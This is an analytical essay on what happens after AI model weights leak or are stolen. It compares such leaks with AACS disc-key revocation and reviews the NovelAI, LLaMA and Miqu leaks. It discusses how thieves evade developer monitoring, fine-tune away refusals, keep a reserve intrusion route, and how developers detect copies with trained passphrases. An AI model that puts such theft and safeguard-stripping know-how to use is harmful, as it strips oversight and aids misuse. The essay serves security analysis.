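# Leaked AI model weights: what outsiders gain and what the developer still controls

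## What a weight leak hands over and what stays with the developer

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them. Together with the code to run them, they make up a working model, so whoever copies the files has the model. A weight leak is any unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control. The person responsible may publish the copy or keep it secret.

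A weight leak gives outsiders a copy of one version of the model. They do not get the developer's later updates, the data centres that serve the model to customers, or the models the developer trains next. For this reason, the usual precedent is AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. When AACS keys leaked, the system's operators revoked them so that they could not unlock new discs, but discs already on sale could still be decrypted. If the comparison holds, a developer loses control of one model but keeps control of its later updates and models. Whether it holds depends on what the files contain, what else a working service needs, and what one wants protection from.

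### From weights to a working service

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, the model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. RAND, a US research organisation, counts all of a model's learnable parameters as weights. It says thieves would want them because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and a copy provides that result without the investment.

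The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the developer trains the model on huge amounts of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. In post-training, the developer teaches it to do both by training it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Recent models also learn at this stage to reason at length before they answer.

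Pretraining and post-training both adjust the same set of weights, so a leak of the finished model includes its reasoning ability and its refusals, and the holder can then try to train the refusals away. A leaked base model is rougher and has no refusal training to remove. In either case, the holder has the model as it was on the day somebody copied it.

A product needs more than a model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Even to start a model, a computer needs a configuration file, which lists the number of layers and their sizes, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads and writes. It also needs code for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. Scaffolding software gives the model tools, such as a browser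 or a memory, and lets it work through long tasks. Filters block harmful requests and answers.

The developer of a hosted model also watches how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, then used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees. Anthropic would not see the same requests if they went to a copy on someone else's machines.

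Running a large leaked model takes expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish having a component from being able to use it, and calculate the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta has published for download. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 GB of memory. The minimum is eight Nvidia H100 chips of 80 GB each, or about $200,000 at $25,000 a chip, before servers, electricity and staff time. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, the minimum rises to 11 chips, or 12 for the longest inputs. Full fine-tuning takes 3.25 TB of memory, about four times as much as loading the model at two bytes per weight. These costs keep out most hobbyists but would not stop a company or a state, and anyone can rent chips instead of buying them.

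The table covers a leak of model files alone, from a developer that normally keeps its weights private.

| Part | Usually in a weight leak | Outsiders can rebuild it | Stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No need, since they have a copy | The original, but no longer exclusively |
| Model configuration and tokenizer | Often, as small files stored beside the weights | Mostly, with some trial and error | No lasting advantage |
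| Inference code | Sometimes | Yes for a standard design; harder if the code relies on in-house libraries | The fastest and cheapest version |
| Scaffolding | No | Yes, though quality varies | Its own version and later improvements |
| Safety filters | No | Yes, but someone bent on misuse has no reason to | Yes, for its own service only |
| User monitoring | No | Only by those who host the copy for others | Yes, for its own service only |
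| Hardware | No | They can buy or rent it | Yes, usually on a far larger scale |
| Staff | No | They can hire, if they find the people | Yes |
| Training data, code and methods | Rarely | In part | Yes, unless the intruder took them too |
| Updates and successor models | No | Only through training of their own | Yes |

A successor model is a later model from the same developer, whether the developer retrains from scratch or continues from the same base.

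People disagree about how much the weights reveal about the developer's methods. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which offers quick reasoning and no data, argues that they reveal the model's architecture and little else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could get the secrets by asking the model. Weights in a standard format include the name and shape of each array, from which an engineer can work out most of the architecture, while a bare list of numbers takes more work. Banerjee adds that a thief skilled enough to reach the weights has probably taken many of the methods as well. If so, the developer keeps fewer secrets after a serious intrusion than after a careless upload.

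### Five events and whether the developer can end them

In a public leak, the weights reach the open internet, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in 2023. The developer can ask hosting sites to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues judge that this deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody saved or reposted. Hosting sites also enforce their rules unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed, and many remain. Those tags mark modified models in general, not leaked ones, so the figure is little evidence of how far a developer could get with a determined takedown campaign. It does show that a model can stay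 easy to find long after someone has removed its safeguards.

A secret theft gives the copy to one party, perhaps a very capable one. The developer cannot stop that party from using it and may never learn of the theft. Banerjee expects a state that stole a model to keep quiet, because discovery would harm its diplomatic relations and because a developer can prove ownership. To do this, the developer trains a hidden response to a passphrase into the model, then tries the passphrase on any service it suspects. The test works only if the thief offers a service to try it on. A public leak gives the model to everyone, but the developer, governments and possible victims know about it and can prepare, whereas a secret theft gives them no warning.

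As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A later incident may have exposed some weights, but it was far less serious than the theft of a leading developer's best model would be. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, suffered two break-ins in October 2026 and later acknowledged that they affected "incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade report, describes these as unfinished model weights. Neither account identifies the models or shows that the intruders have anything they could run.

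Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, are models whose developers deliberately published the weights. Publishing weights is as irreversible as leaking them, but a developer that plans to publish can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and release it to small groups first. A developer that expected to keep its weights private may have done none of this, because it was relying on filters and monitoring that run on its own servers and don't cover leaked copies.

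Criminals can also run a model without copying it, by stealing a paying customer's passwords or access keys and using the hosted model at that customer's expense. Google's security researchers call this LLMjacking. They found that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before access was cut off, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Cancelling the key ends the intruder's access to the model, because they have no copy of its files.

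A developer keeps some control over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It can close the accounts that collect its model's outputs, and Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that OpenAI had disabled one large campaign by 28 July 2026. But a developer cannot take back the outputs already collected or the model trained on them.

### The snapshot argument

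The case for thinking that a leak does the developer only limited and temporary damage runs as follows:

1. A leak copies a model's weights as they stood on one day.
2. The developer keeps improving its models, and neither the updates nor the successor models reach the people who hold the copy.
3. Those people cannot improve the copy as fast as the developer improves its own models, because they lack its data, methods, chips and staff.
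4. Customers and rivals value a model by comparison with the best one they can get.

The leaked copy therefore falls further behind the developer's newer models. The developer loses the advantage of being the only one able to offer a model, but only for the leaked model and for a limited time.

The second premise holds only if the intruder has gone, because someone who still has access can copy the next model too. An old copy may also help an attacker against the new model. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, which are harder to find through a service that the provider controls and monitors. A successor built on the same base would presumably be especially similar to the leaked model.

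Most of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can keep up. They can fine-tune the copy, build better scaffolding around it, or distil newer models into it, and how far this gets them is an empirical question. Banerjee also describes a case in which the gap would shrink. If a developer were using an unreleased model that made its AI research five times faster, a lagging country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor. The copy would then be most valuable for the successors it helped to build. The fivefold speedup is hypothetical, but the possibility means that the snapshot argument is weakest for the models a state would most want to steal.

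Bengio and colleagues' finding that the release of weights is irreversible counts against this conclusion. Once the files are available for download, nobody can recall all the copies. A company that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but it cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix for weights it has published. Bengio and colleagues are discussing deliberate releases, but the point applies more strongly to leaks, because the developer may not know who holds the model, and a holder who wants it for harmful purposes has good reason to refuse a patch that would prevent that use.

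### Keeping a lead and preventing misuse

Both positions can be right, because "protection" can mean protecting the developer's commercial or strategic lead over its rivals, or protecting the public from people who misuse the model.

A developer can regain its lead over rivals by releasing a better model, but the leaked model can still be misused in all the ways it could before. Suppose a leaked model can talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Six months later the developer releases a much better model with strong safeguards, keeps its customers, and pulls ahead of its rivals again. Anyone with the leaked copy can still get the same instructions from it. Conversely, if a model with no dangerous abilities leaks, the developer may lose sales while the public is no less safe.

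The danger from a leaked snapshot can still fall over time. Software makers fix the flaws that an old model can exploit, and firms that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. These defences come from the rest of society and don't depend on the developer's next model. The additional harm from a leak also falls as open-weight models catch up, and Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them on prominent benchmarks. This is not very reassuring, since the leak then adds less harm only because everybody has the ability anyway.

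Several kinds of evidence bear on how much of each sort of protection a developer keeps:

- The AACS record shows how long revocation held in a system whose designers had planned for leaks, though a disc key cannot learn anything new and a model can.
- Case reports of leaked weights show how copies spread and what developers managed to do about it. They are few, and they leave out any theft that nobody noticed.
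- Measurements of running cost and of progress on benchmarks can put numbers on how quickly a snapshot loses its commercial value.
- Fine-tuning experiments show what it costs outsiders to remove refusals or add abilities.
- Products that firms have built on other developers' weights show whether outsiders can keep an old model competitive, mostly in cases where the developer allowed it.
- Formal models and scenarios of theft cannot establish what will happen, but they show which assumptions the answer depends on.

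## How AACS key revocation protected later discs, and for how long

AACS LA, the company that licenses the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), supplies the secret keys that go into players and the key data that factories put on each disc. The system's designers expected some players' keys to leak, so they needed a way to revoke those keys while everyone else's player kept working.

Revocation is difficult because many players never go online. In *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (2001), Naor, Naor and Lotspiech worked out how to exclude chosen users when their devices do not update themselves between messages. Lotspiech, of IBM, gives the example of a disc player, which has only its factory keys and the disc in its tray to work with. AACS LA therefore puts the revocation data on the discs, so it cannot affect discs already sold.

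### From the player's keys to the film

AACS LA's *AACS Spec Prerecorded Final 0.953* (2019) sets out how a player gets from its own keys to the picture. Leaving out some checks, there are four steps:

1. The player holds 253 secret device keys, which its maker installed.
2. The disc carries a media key block, a list of encrypted copies of a single number called the media key. From its device keys, the player computes a processing key, which decrypts one of the copies.
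3. The player combines the media key with the disc's volume ID, a number stored where home recorders cannot copy it. It uses the result to decrypt the title key.
4. The title key decrypts the film.

The harm from a leak depends on which key gets out. A title key decrypts one film. A processing key decrypts every disc whose media key block contains a copy of the media key encrypted with that processing key, provided the attacker can also read the volume ID. A set of device keys is the most useful to an attacker, who can use it to derive the processing key for each new disc until AACS LA revokes the set.

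### Eight players, one of them revoked

AACS places players at the bottom of a tree of keys. In a tree with eight players, numbered 1 to 8, the players form four pairs, the pairs form two groups of four, and the two groups meet at the top. Each player, pair and group has its own key, and so does the top, which makes 15 keys. Anyone who has a key can compute the keys below it, but not those above it.

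Player 3's maker installs three of these keys: those of group 5–8, pair 1–2 and player 4. From them, player 3 can compute 11 of the 15 keys, but not the four on its own path to the top, which belong to player 3, pair 3–4, group 1–4 and the top itself. The same rule applies to every player. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* explains that a player cannot compute its own key, but any other player can.

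AACS LA uses this to exclude a single player:

| Disc | Key that encrypts the media key | Players that can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Old disc, first copy of its media key | Group 5–8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Old disc, second copy of its media key | Group 1–4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| New disc, only copy of its media key | Player 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

All eight players can play the old disc. Then someone extracts the keys of player 3 and posts them online. For the next disc, AACS LA chooses a new media key and encrypts it under the key of player 3. The seven other players can compute that key and play the disc, but player 3 and anyone using the posted keys cannot. The posted keys still open the old disc, which hasn't changed, because they include the key of group 5–8.

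If player 6's keys leak as well, AACS LA cannot simply add a second copy under player 6's key, because players 3 and 6 can each compute the other's key. So each group and each pair also has its own smaller key tree, and only its members hold keys from that tree. AACS LA encrypts the media key once for everyone in group 1–4 except player 3, and once for everyone in group 5–8 except player 6. On average, AACS LA needs 1.28 encrypted copies per revoked player, so the block stays small even after many leaks.

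The smaller trees mean each player must store more keys. With *n* levels below the top, a player needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 keys. That is six in this example and 253 for a tree of 22 levels, the number in a real player.

The rule that old discs stay readable has one exception. New discs carry the latest list of revoked playback programs, and a PC's disc drive keeps the newest list it has read. Once the owner has inserted a new disc, the drive can reject a revoked program even when the disc in it is an old one. CDRinfo's *AACS Under Attack* calls this "host revocation". It works only if the drive enforces the list. In April 2007 hobbyists found a way to modify the firmware of the Xbox 360's HD DVD drive, and according to commenters on a Princeton University blog, the modified drive supplied the volume ID without checking whether the program had been revoked.

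### What happened in 2007

The first attacks were on playback programs for PCs, where the keys have to pass through memory that the computer's owner can read.

| Date | Event | Days from the leak of the processing key |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2006 | A programmer called muslix64 publishes a tool for decrypting HD DVDs and claims to have found film keys in a PC's memory | −47 |
| 11 February 2007 | A forum user called arnezami publishes a processing key | 0 |
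| 24 February | Another user posts a device key from the WinDVD program | 13 |
| 16 April | AACS LA announces that it has revoked the keys of affected programs | 64 |
| 17 May | SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updates its copying program to handle the new discs | 95 |
| 22 May | The first discs that exclude the leaked keys are due in shops | 100 |
| 23 May | An anonymous commenter posts the processing key for the new discs | 101 |

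The key that arnezami published could apparently decrypt every disc then on sale. Computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman explained why in *AACS*, a February post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). All the discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them, so any one of the 512 was enough to decrypt every disc. If AACS LA had used different sets of keys on different discs, arnezami would have needed to extract many more keys to decrypt them all.

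Varying the keys would also have helped AACS LA find the source of a leak. The single key narrowed the search to about 0.2% of all possible players, and each further key would have narrowed it more. AACS had another set of keys for tracing, but the Princeton researchers had not seen a disc that used them. One commenter thought AACS LA had little reason to bother, since everyone knew the keys came from WinDVD and PowerDVD.

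AACS LA also tried to get the key taken off the internet. On 17 April it sent a notice demanding that Google stop returning search results for the key. On 1 May, Digg, a news-sharing site, removed posts containing the key after receiving a similar letter, and its users responded by posting the key everywhere they could. By 4 May, a Google search found almost 700,000 pages containing it. Revocation was much more effective than the letters because it made the key useless for new discs, however many people had it, but neither measure protected discs already sold.

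### Why the new discs took 100 days

Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* reported on 18 May that AACS LA's agreement with player makers required it to give them ninety days' notice before revoking their keys. The notice gave them time to update their products. The new discs went on sale on 22 May, and ninety days before that was 21 February. If the makers got their full notice before the sale date, AACS LA must have decided what to do within ten days of arnezami's post, and almost all of the delay came after that decision.

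AACS LA also had to avoid cutting off honest customers. A hardware player can have its own keys, but every copy of a given version of WinDVD shared the same keys, so revoking them would have shut out everybody who had bought the program. In its public notice, AACS LA told customers to download an update with new keys. The online update also let the software companies check that people had installed it before discs with the revocation reached the shops.

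Writing the update took time as well. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that new keys alone would have been useless, because attackers could have found them by repeating their earlier analysis. The companies had to reorganise the programs so that attackers would have to start again. The post dates AACS LA's announcement of the updates to 6 April, ten days before the date usually given for the revocation announcement. Some studios reportedly postponed releases while they waited. One commenter argued instead that protecting the software was easy, and that coordinating the studios, AACS LA, the software companies and the disc factories was the slow part.

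### SlySoft's reserve key

Customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the revocation had stopped the leaked keys from working on them. On 17 May, five days before the discs were due on sale, SlySoft released its update, which let its program copy them.

According to Princeton CITP, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player, kept it secret, and switched to it only after AACS LA had revoked all the publicly known keys. This is an inference from the timing. SlySoft had said that its program did not depend on leaked keys, but gave no details.

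If the inference is right, the ninety-day notice strongly favoured SlySoft. AACS LA could find out which player SlySoft had cracked by examining the program. One commenter described how to do this without taking the program apart. AACS LA would press a test disc that only half of the possible players could read, see whether the program copied it, and keep halving the candidates. With two billion possible players, this would take about 31 discs. But after identifying the player, AACS LA would have to wait another ninety days before new discs could exclude it. An attacker with four reserve keys could therefore keep a copying program working for about a year without cracking another player. Princeton CITP expected that even with a shorter notice period, mastering and shipping discs would take at least several weeks.

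How long revocation protected the new discs depended on the attacker. It worked immediately and permanently against someone who had only the February key. It gave no protection against SlySoft's customers, and against the public it lasted one day after the planned release. Even a short delay would have been worth something to the studios, because a disc earns most of its money soon after release in the mathematical model in Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007).

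The new processing key also appeared later than predicted. The guess on Felten and Halderman's Princeton CITP blog was that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the updated software, but the key became public 47 days after 6 April. This is not a clean test of the forecast, because nobody could try a key on the new discs until early copies got out, and the key may not have come from the updated software.

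### Later rounds

Evidence for later rounds comes mostly from hobbyist forum posts. Discs with another new key block appeared around 6 April 2008, and SlySoft had an update by 11 April. Forum users reported that the next version was broken on the day it came out, 26 August 2008. Reports of working keys or a decrypted disc took longer for two further versions. They came on 20 March 2009 for the version from about 3 September 2008, after 198 days, and on 6 April 2009 for the version from about 9 October 2008, after 179 days.

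The jump from days to months doesn't necessarily mean that the protection improved, because the short gaps measure how quickly a company updated its program and the long ones measure how quickly somebody published a result. SlySoft may have been copying the same discs months before those results were published. AACS LA was still issuing new key blocks in 2022, more than fifteen years after the first leak.

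The Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted DVDs, used short 40-bit keys and had no way to revoke a leaked one. After programmers broke it in 1999, the same method worked on existing discs and later releases. With AACS, by contrast, attackers had to keep finding new keys. A commenter on the May 2007 post thought AACS could at most prevent a copying program that never needed updating, and he considered this rather futile if attackers could keep up.

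Turnbull took a more favourable view in a 2012 filing with the US Copyright Office, arguing that revocation had helped AACS to resist easy "hacks". He wanted to keep the legal ban on breaking AACS, so he had reason to present the system as strong. Still, both accounts fit the record, because revocation made new films harder to copy but did not stop the copying. A determined company could copy some new discs within days, but a person using an old program with revoked keys could not copy them at all.

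### How far the comparison with model weights goes

After a leak of either disc keys or model weights, the old material generally stays exposed while the owner keeps control of new material. But weights differ from disc keys in four ways, most of which weaken the developer's position.

**Leaked weights need no key and keep running.** They resemble a decrypted film more than a leaked key. On 13 January 2007, somebody uploaded an unprotected copy of the film *Serenity* to a file-sharing network. Revoking keys could not stop people from playing that copy, because it no longer required a key.

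AACS LA could act against people with leaked keys because they wanted new films, which came on discs with new key blocks. Someone with a complete leaked model needs nothing more from the developer, so there is no later release that could carry a revocation. Host revocation has no equivalent either, because a licensed PC drive checks whether AACS LA has revoked a program, while an ordinary AI chip runs whatever model its owner loads.

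A developer could encrypt its weights and give the key only to approved machines. This would help if a thief took only the encrypted files. However, a machine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the attackers of 2006 and 2007 found AACS keys while playback programs were running. A guarded data centre is much harder to get into than a home PC, but anyone who copies the decrypted weights out of one can run the model without the key.

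Studios sold their new discs to everyone, including the attackers, and relied on the new key block to make the old keys useless. A developer has nothing to revoke after a model leaks. Its successor model stays out of reach only as long as the developer can keep intruders away from the machines that hold the files.

In one respect this is better protection than AACS had, because AACS attackers had players in their own homes and could study them for as long as they liked. To get a successor model's weights, outsiders have to break into the developer's systems again or get help from an insider. The gaps of a few days in the AACS record are therefore poor evidence of how long a successor's weights would stay secret.

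But keeping the successor secret depends on finding out how the first copy got out, and SlySoft's tactic of holding a key in reserve would work here too. An intruder could arrange a second way in, such as another employee's password, and leave it unused until the developer had closed the first. SlySoft could make money from its reserve key only by releasing its program, which AACS LA could then examine. A thief who keeps a stolen model secret may leave the developer with nothing comparable to examine.

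The delays also differ. A developer can change its passwords without giving ninety days' notice, but it has to train a successor model unless it had one ready when the leak happened. Until it releases a better model, the best product it can sell is the one outsiders already have.

**A successor may share its base model with the leaked one.** In AACS, the factory picks a random title key for each film, so one film's key can't decrypt another film. But AACS LA used the same 512 processing keys for every disc, so a single leak unlocked all the discs.

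A developer that builds its next model on the same base as the leaked one reuses far more than that. People with the leaked copy already have a model built on that base, with much of the same general knowledge, and lack only the new model's additional training. Retraining from scratch would be the equivalent of choosing a new random key. A computer can generate a key almost instantly, but pretraining is so slow and expensive that a developer is unlikely to repeat it just because an older model has leaked.

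The successor still has value to its owner. Most of its advantage may come from the new training, which outsiders cannot recover from the old weights. But outsiders can learn much more from the leak about a light update than about an entirely new system.

The February 2007 processing key could open a set of films that stopped growing once studios had switched to the new key block. Nothing in the AACS record resembles what people with leaked weights can do in principle, which is train them further to make new models. How well this works is a question for the fine-tuning experiments.

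An old model can replace a new one, but an old film cannot. A company that wants help with its accounts might be happy with last year's model, especially if outsiders have improved it since the leak, whereas a viewer who wants to see this year's film will not be satisfied with a free copy of last year's. A studio therefore only needed the old key not to open the new disc, while a developer also needs the new model to be better than anything outsiders can make from the leaked copy, by enough that customers will pay for it.

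## Case reports of leaked model weights

Three leaks of AI models are publicly documented well enough to show what happened afterwards. In October 2022 hackers stole the image model of NovelAI, a US subscription service. In March 2023 someone posted a link to Meta's LLaMA language models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's language models, which became known as Miqu.

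| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escaped | The image model then in use, training code and private code archives | Base models in four sizes | A compressed copy of one older model |
| What was missing | The online service and the computing power behind it | Training to follow instructions | The weights at full precision |
| What outsiders did | Ran it for free and merged it into new models | Ran it at home and fine-tuned it | Converted it to a trainable format and fine-tuned it |
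| What the developer did | Sent takedown notices | Sent takedown notices | Confirmed the leak and jokingly asked for credit |
| How the next version fared | Stayed closed; by 2023 users rated it far above the leaked one | Meta published it openly | Mistral sold it as a closed model |

Only NovelAI was selling the general public access to the model that leaked. Its case is therefore the best test of how a leak affects exclusive value, which is what a developer gains from being the only one able to offer a model.

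### NovelAI and the models descended from the leak

NovelAI started in 2021 as a story-writing service. On 3 October 2022 it added an image generator, made by training Stable Diffusion, a published image model, on a large collection of anime drawings. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that hackers attacked NovelAI's server three days later and released the model. Subscribers were paying $10 to $25 a month, but anyone with a suitable computer could now make the same kind of picture for free.

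The hackers took much more than the weights. Their list of contents, which a user reproduced on Genius-Society's *NovelAI Mirror*, includes the model NovelAI was using in production, the code for training and running it, and copies of the company's private code archives. This case fits Banerjee's guess that a thief who reaches the weights will probably take the methods too.

Outsiders studied the code as well as running the model. An anonymous users' guide, *NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2023), uses the code to explain how the company prepared its training pictures. NovelAI left out comics and labelled each picture with a random-order selection of its tags from Danbooru, an online archive of anime art. But NovelAI disclosed some of its methods itself, publishing a technical account of its changes to Stable Diffusion within days of the leak. One change was to take the meaning of a prompt from the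 second-to-last layer of the text-reading network instead of the last.

Many of the new models were made by merging, which means averaging the weights of two or more models that share a design. Merging needs no training and little computing power, and the result has some traits of each original model. OrangeMixs was a well-known collection of merged anime models. Its maker, WarriorMama777, acknowledged that many of the merged models used NovelAI's and that NovelAI's model data had been leaked. The recipe for one of them, AOM3, lists two NovelAI models and Anything V3, a community model whose origins users disputed.

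Soon even a cooperative model maker could not always tell NovelAI whether a model contained its leaked weights. In a discussion thread titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base for this model?*, a user who wanted to avoid the stolen weights asked the maker of another model whether it contained them. The maker answered that they were not the base but might have come in through a merge, and that he had forgotten which models he used. He planned to build the next version without the leaked weights, but was putting it off because remaking the model would be expensive.

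NovelAI tried to stop the distribution of the leaked files. A forum thread on Anything V3 quotes two complaints it sent to Google on 12 November 2022 about shared notebooks (web pages that run code on Google's computers) that distributed the files. On 30 November NovelAI's owner, Anlatan (2022), asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a repository (a project's folder of files) and 23 copies of it. It had caught the same user once before. The company also accused the developer of the most popular free interface for Stable Diffusion of copying its code, although Analytics India Magazine reported that his code was public before NovelAI's.

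Zhang and colleagues used the leak of NovelAI's model to study what happens to human artists when a model becomes free. They collected 197,068 orders placed between January 2022 and February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission art. They compared orders for full-body character drawings, which the model does well, with orders for wallpaper, which it does not. They report that after the leak, the average price of character drawings fell by 64%, the number of orders rose by 121% and total revenue rose by 56%. Most of the growth came from cheap orders for personal use, and artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the completed orders.

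The first three percentages cannot all be right. Revenue is price times the number of orders, so a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would have cut revenue by about 20%. The percentages are changes in logarithms read directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. Converted properly, the estimates are a 47% fall in price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue, which are consistent. The result still depends on one affected market and one comparison market. Anything else that changed demand for character drawings that autumn, such as the spread of other free image models, would look like an effect of the leak.

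The study measured artists' income and had no figures on NovelAI's subscriptions, but it suggests that some of the copying cost the company no sales. Zhang and colleagues chose China because official restrictions, language and payment problems meant that people there could hardly use foreign image services before the leak. NovelAI therefore could not have sold to most Chinese users of the leaked model.

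NovelAI's later models were much better than the leaked V1. V2, which never leaked, had the same architecture as V1 and a slightly higher resolution. V3 came out on 15 November 2023, thirteen months after the theft. NovelAI built it on SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI had published (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024, *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*). Outsiders could download SDXL too, so V3's advantage had to come from NovelAI's own training data, methods and chips.

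According to *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, the new model made much better pictures than the leaked one and understood many more tags. It could also imitate specific artists, whose names the company had filtered out of V1's training labels. According to the guide, free models would catch up only if skilled, well-funded researchers gave their work away, or if V3 leaked too. This is one enthusiast's judgement, made without measurements, about the free models of 2023 and 2024.

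NovelAI trained its models from scratch from V4 onwards. Its *Image Generation Models* page lists V1 as retired and V5 as the current model, twice the size of V4.5 and built with 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. NovelAI had published V1's weights for research and personal use by 11 September 2024, when a user called TheFresh (2024) suggested corrections to the download page in *Update README.md*.

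Within two years, the company was giving away the model that hackers had stolen from it. This fits the snapshot argument better than anything in the other two cases. But it cannot show how fast V1 would have lost its value without the leak, because a company has less reason to guard a model that outsiders already have.

### LLaMA and the researchers who had permission

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A BitTorrent link to the weights appeared on 4chan on Friday 3 March. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no central site has to host it. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone asked Meta to add it to the company's GitHub page.

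The download contained models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, LLaMA did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. But these were base models, so people who wanted an assistant like ChatGPT had to train them to follow instructions.

University researchers quickly showed how to do this. On 13 March a Stanford team presented Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. On 30 March a group from several US universities presented Vicuna, made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight version on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online.

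Alpaca and Vicuna could have been built without the 4chan leak of LLaMA, although people often cite them as results of it. Both teams were the kind of academic researchers that Meta had invited to apply for access. Their work shows how little extra training a base model needed to become a passable assistant, which is bad news for any developer whose base model leaks.

The leak had more effect on who could use the results. The Vicuna team first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to add them to the original weights. Anyone without Meta's permission could add them to the leaked copy instead. Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp, published on 10 March, could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. It contained no weights, and most of the hobbyists who tried it presumably got theirs from the leak. Nobody recorded which copy each person used, so the division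 between licensed and unlicensed work is clear only for the famous projects.

Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice reported one, publicised by the head of Hugging Face, against a user's LLaMA repository. On 20 March, when the files had been circulating for 17 days, a firm acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights by a programmer known as shawwn. The request named one repository, but GitHub applied it to all 403 repositories in the network because the named one had more than 100 copies and Meta's agent claimed that most of them infringed too.

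On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially. People with the leaked LLaMA could then get a better model legally, so they had little reason to keep using the old one.

This case is a weak test of the snapshot argument because Meta did not sell access to LLaMA and chose to give up exclusive control of its successor. It is unclear whether the leak influenced that choice. Meta described even the first, restricted release as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research, according to CyberScoop, so the company may have been moving towards an open release anyway.

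### Miqu, an old model that was still competitive

On about 28 January 2024, a user named Miqu Dev posted a 70-billion-parameter language model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and that some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose, since the company often released models without announcing them.

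Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied on X on 31 January (TechBriefly, 2024). He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the files were a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2 so that it could quickly offer a model to a few selected customers. The training finished on 27 September 2023, the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first public model. Mensch added that Mistral had made good progress since then.

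Mistral had an obvious interest in presenting the leaked model as an outdated snapshot. The model was four months old when it leaked, but it was not yet obsolete. In users' first tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company was selling at the time. These were informal comparisons made in the first few days, but if they were roughly right, outsiders had something close to Mistral's best product for a while.

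Mistral had compressed the model by quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. This makes a model cheaper to run but somewhat less accurate, and ordinary training software cannot easily work with the result. The compression held outsiders up only briefly. By the time Mensch replied, a user called 152334H had converted the files back to a standard format. The conversion could not recover the digits lost to rounding, but it produced a model that others could fine-tune.

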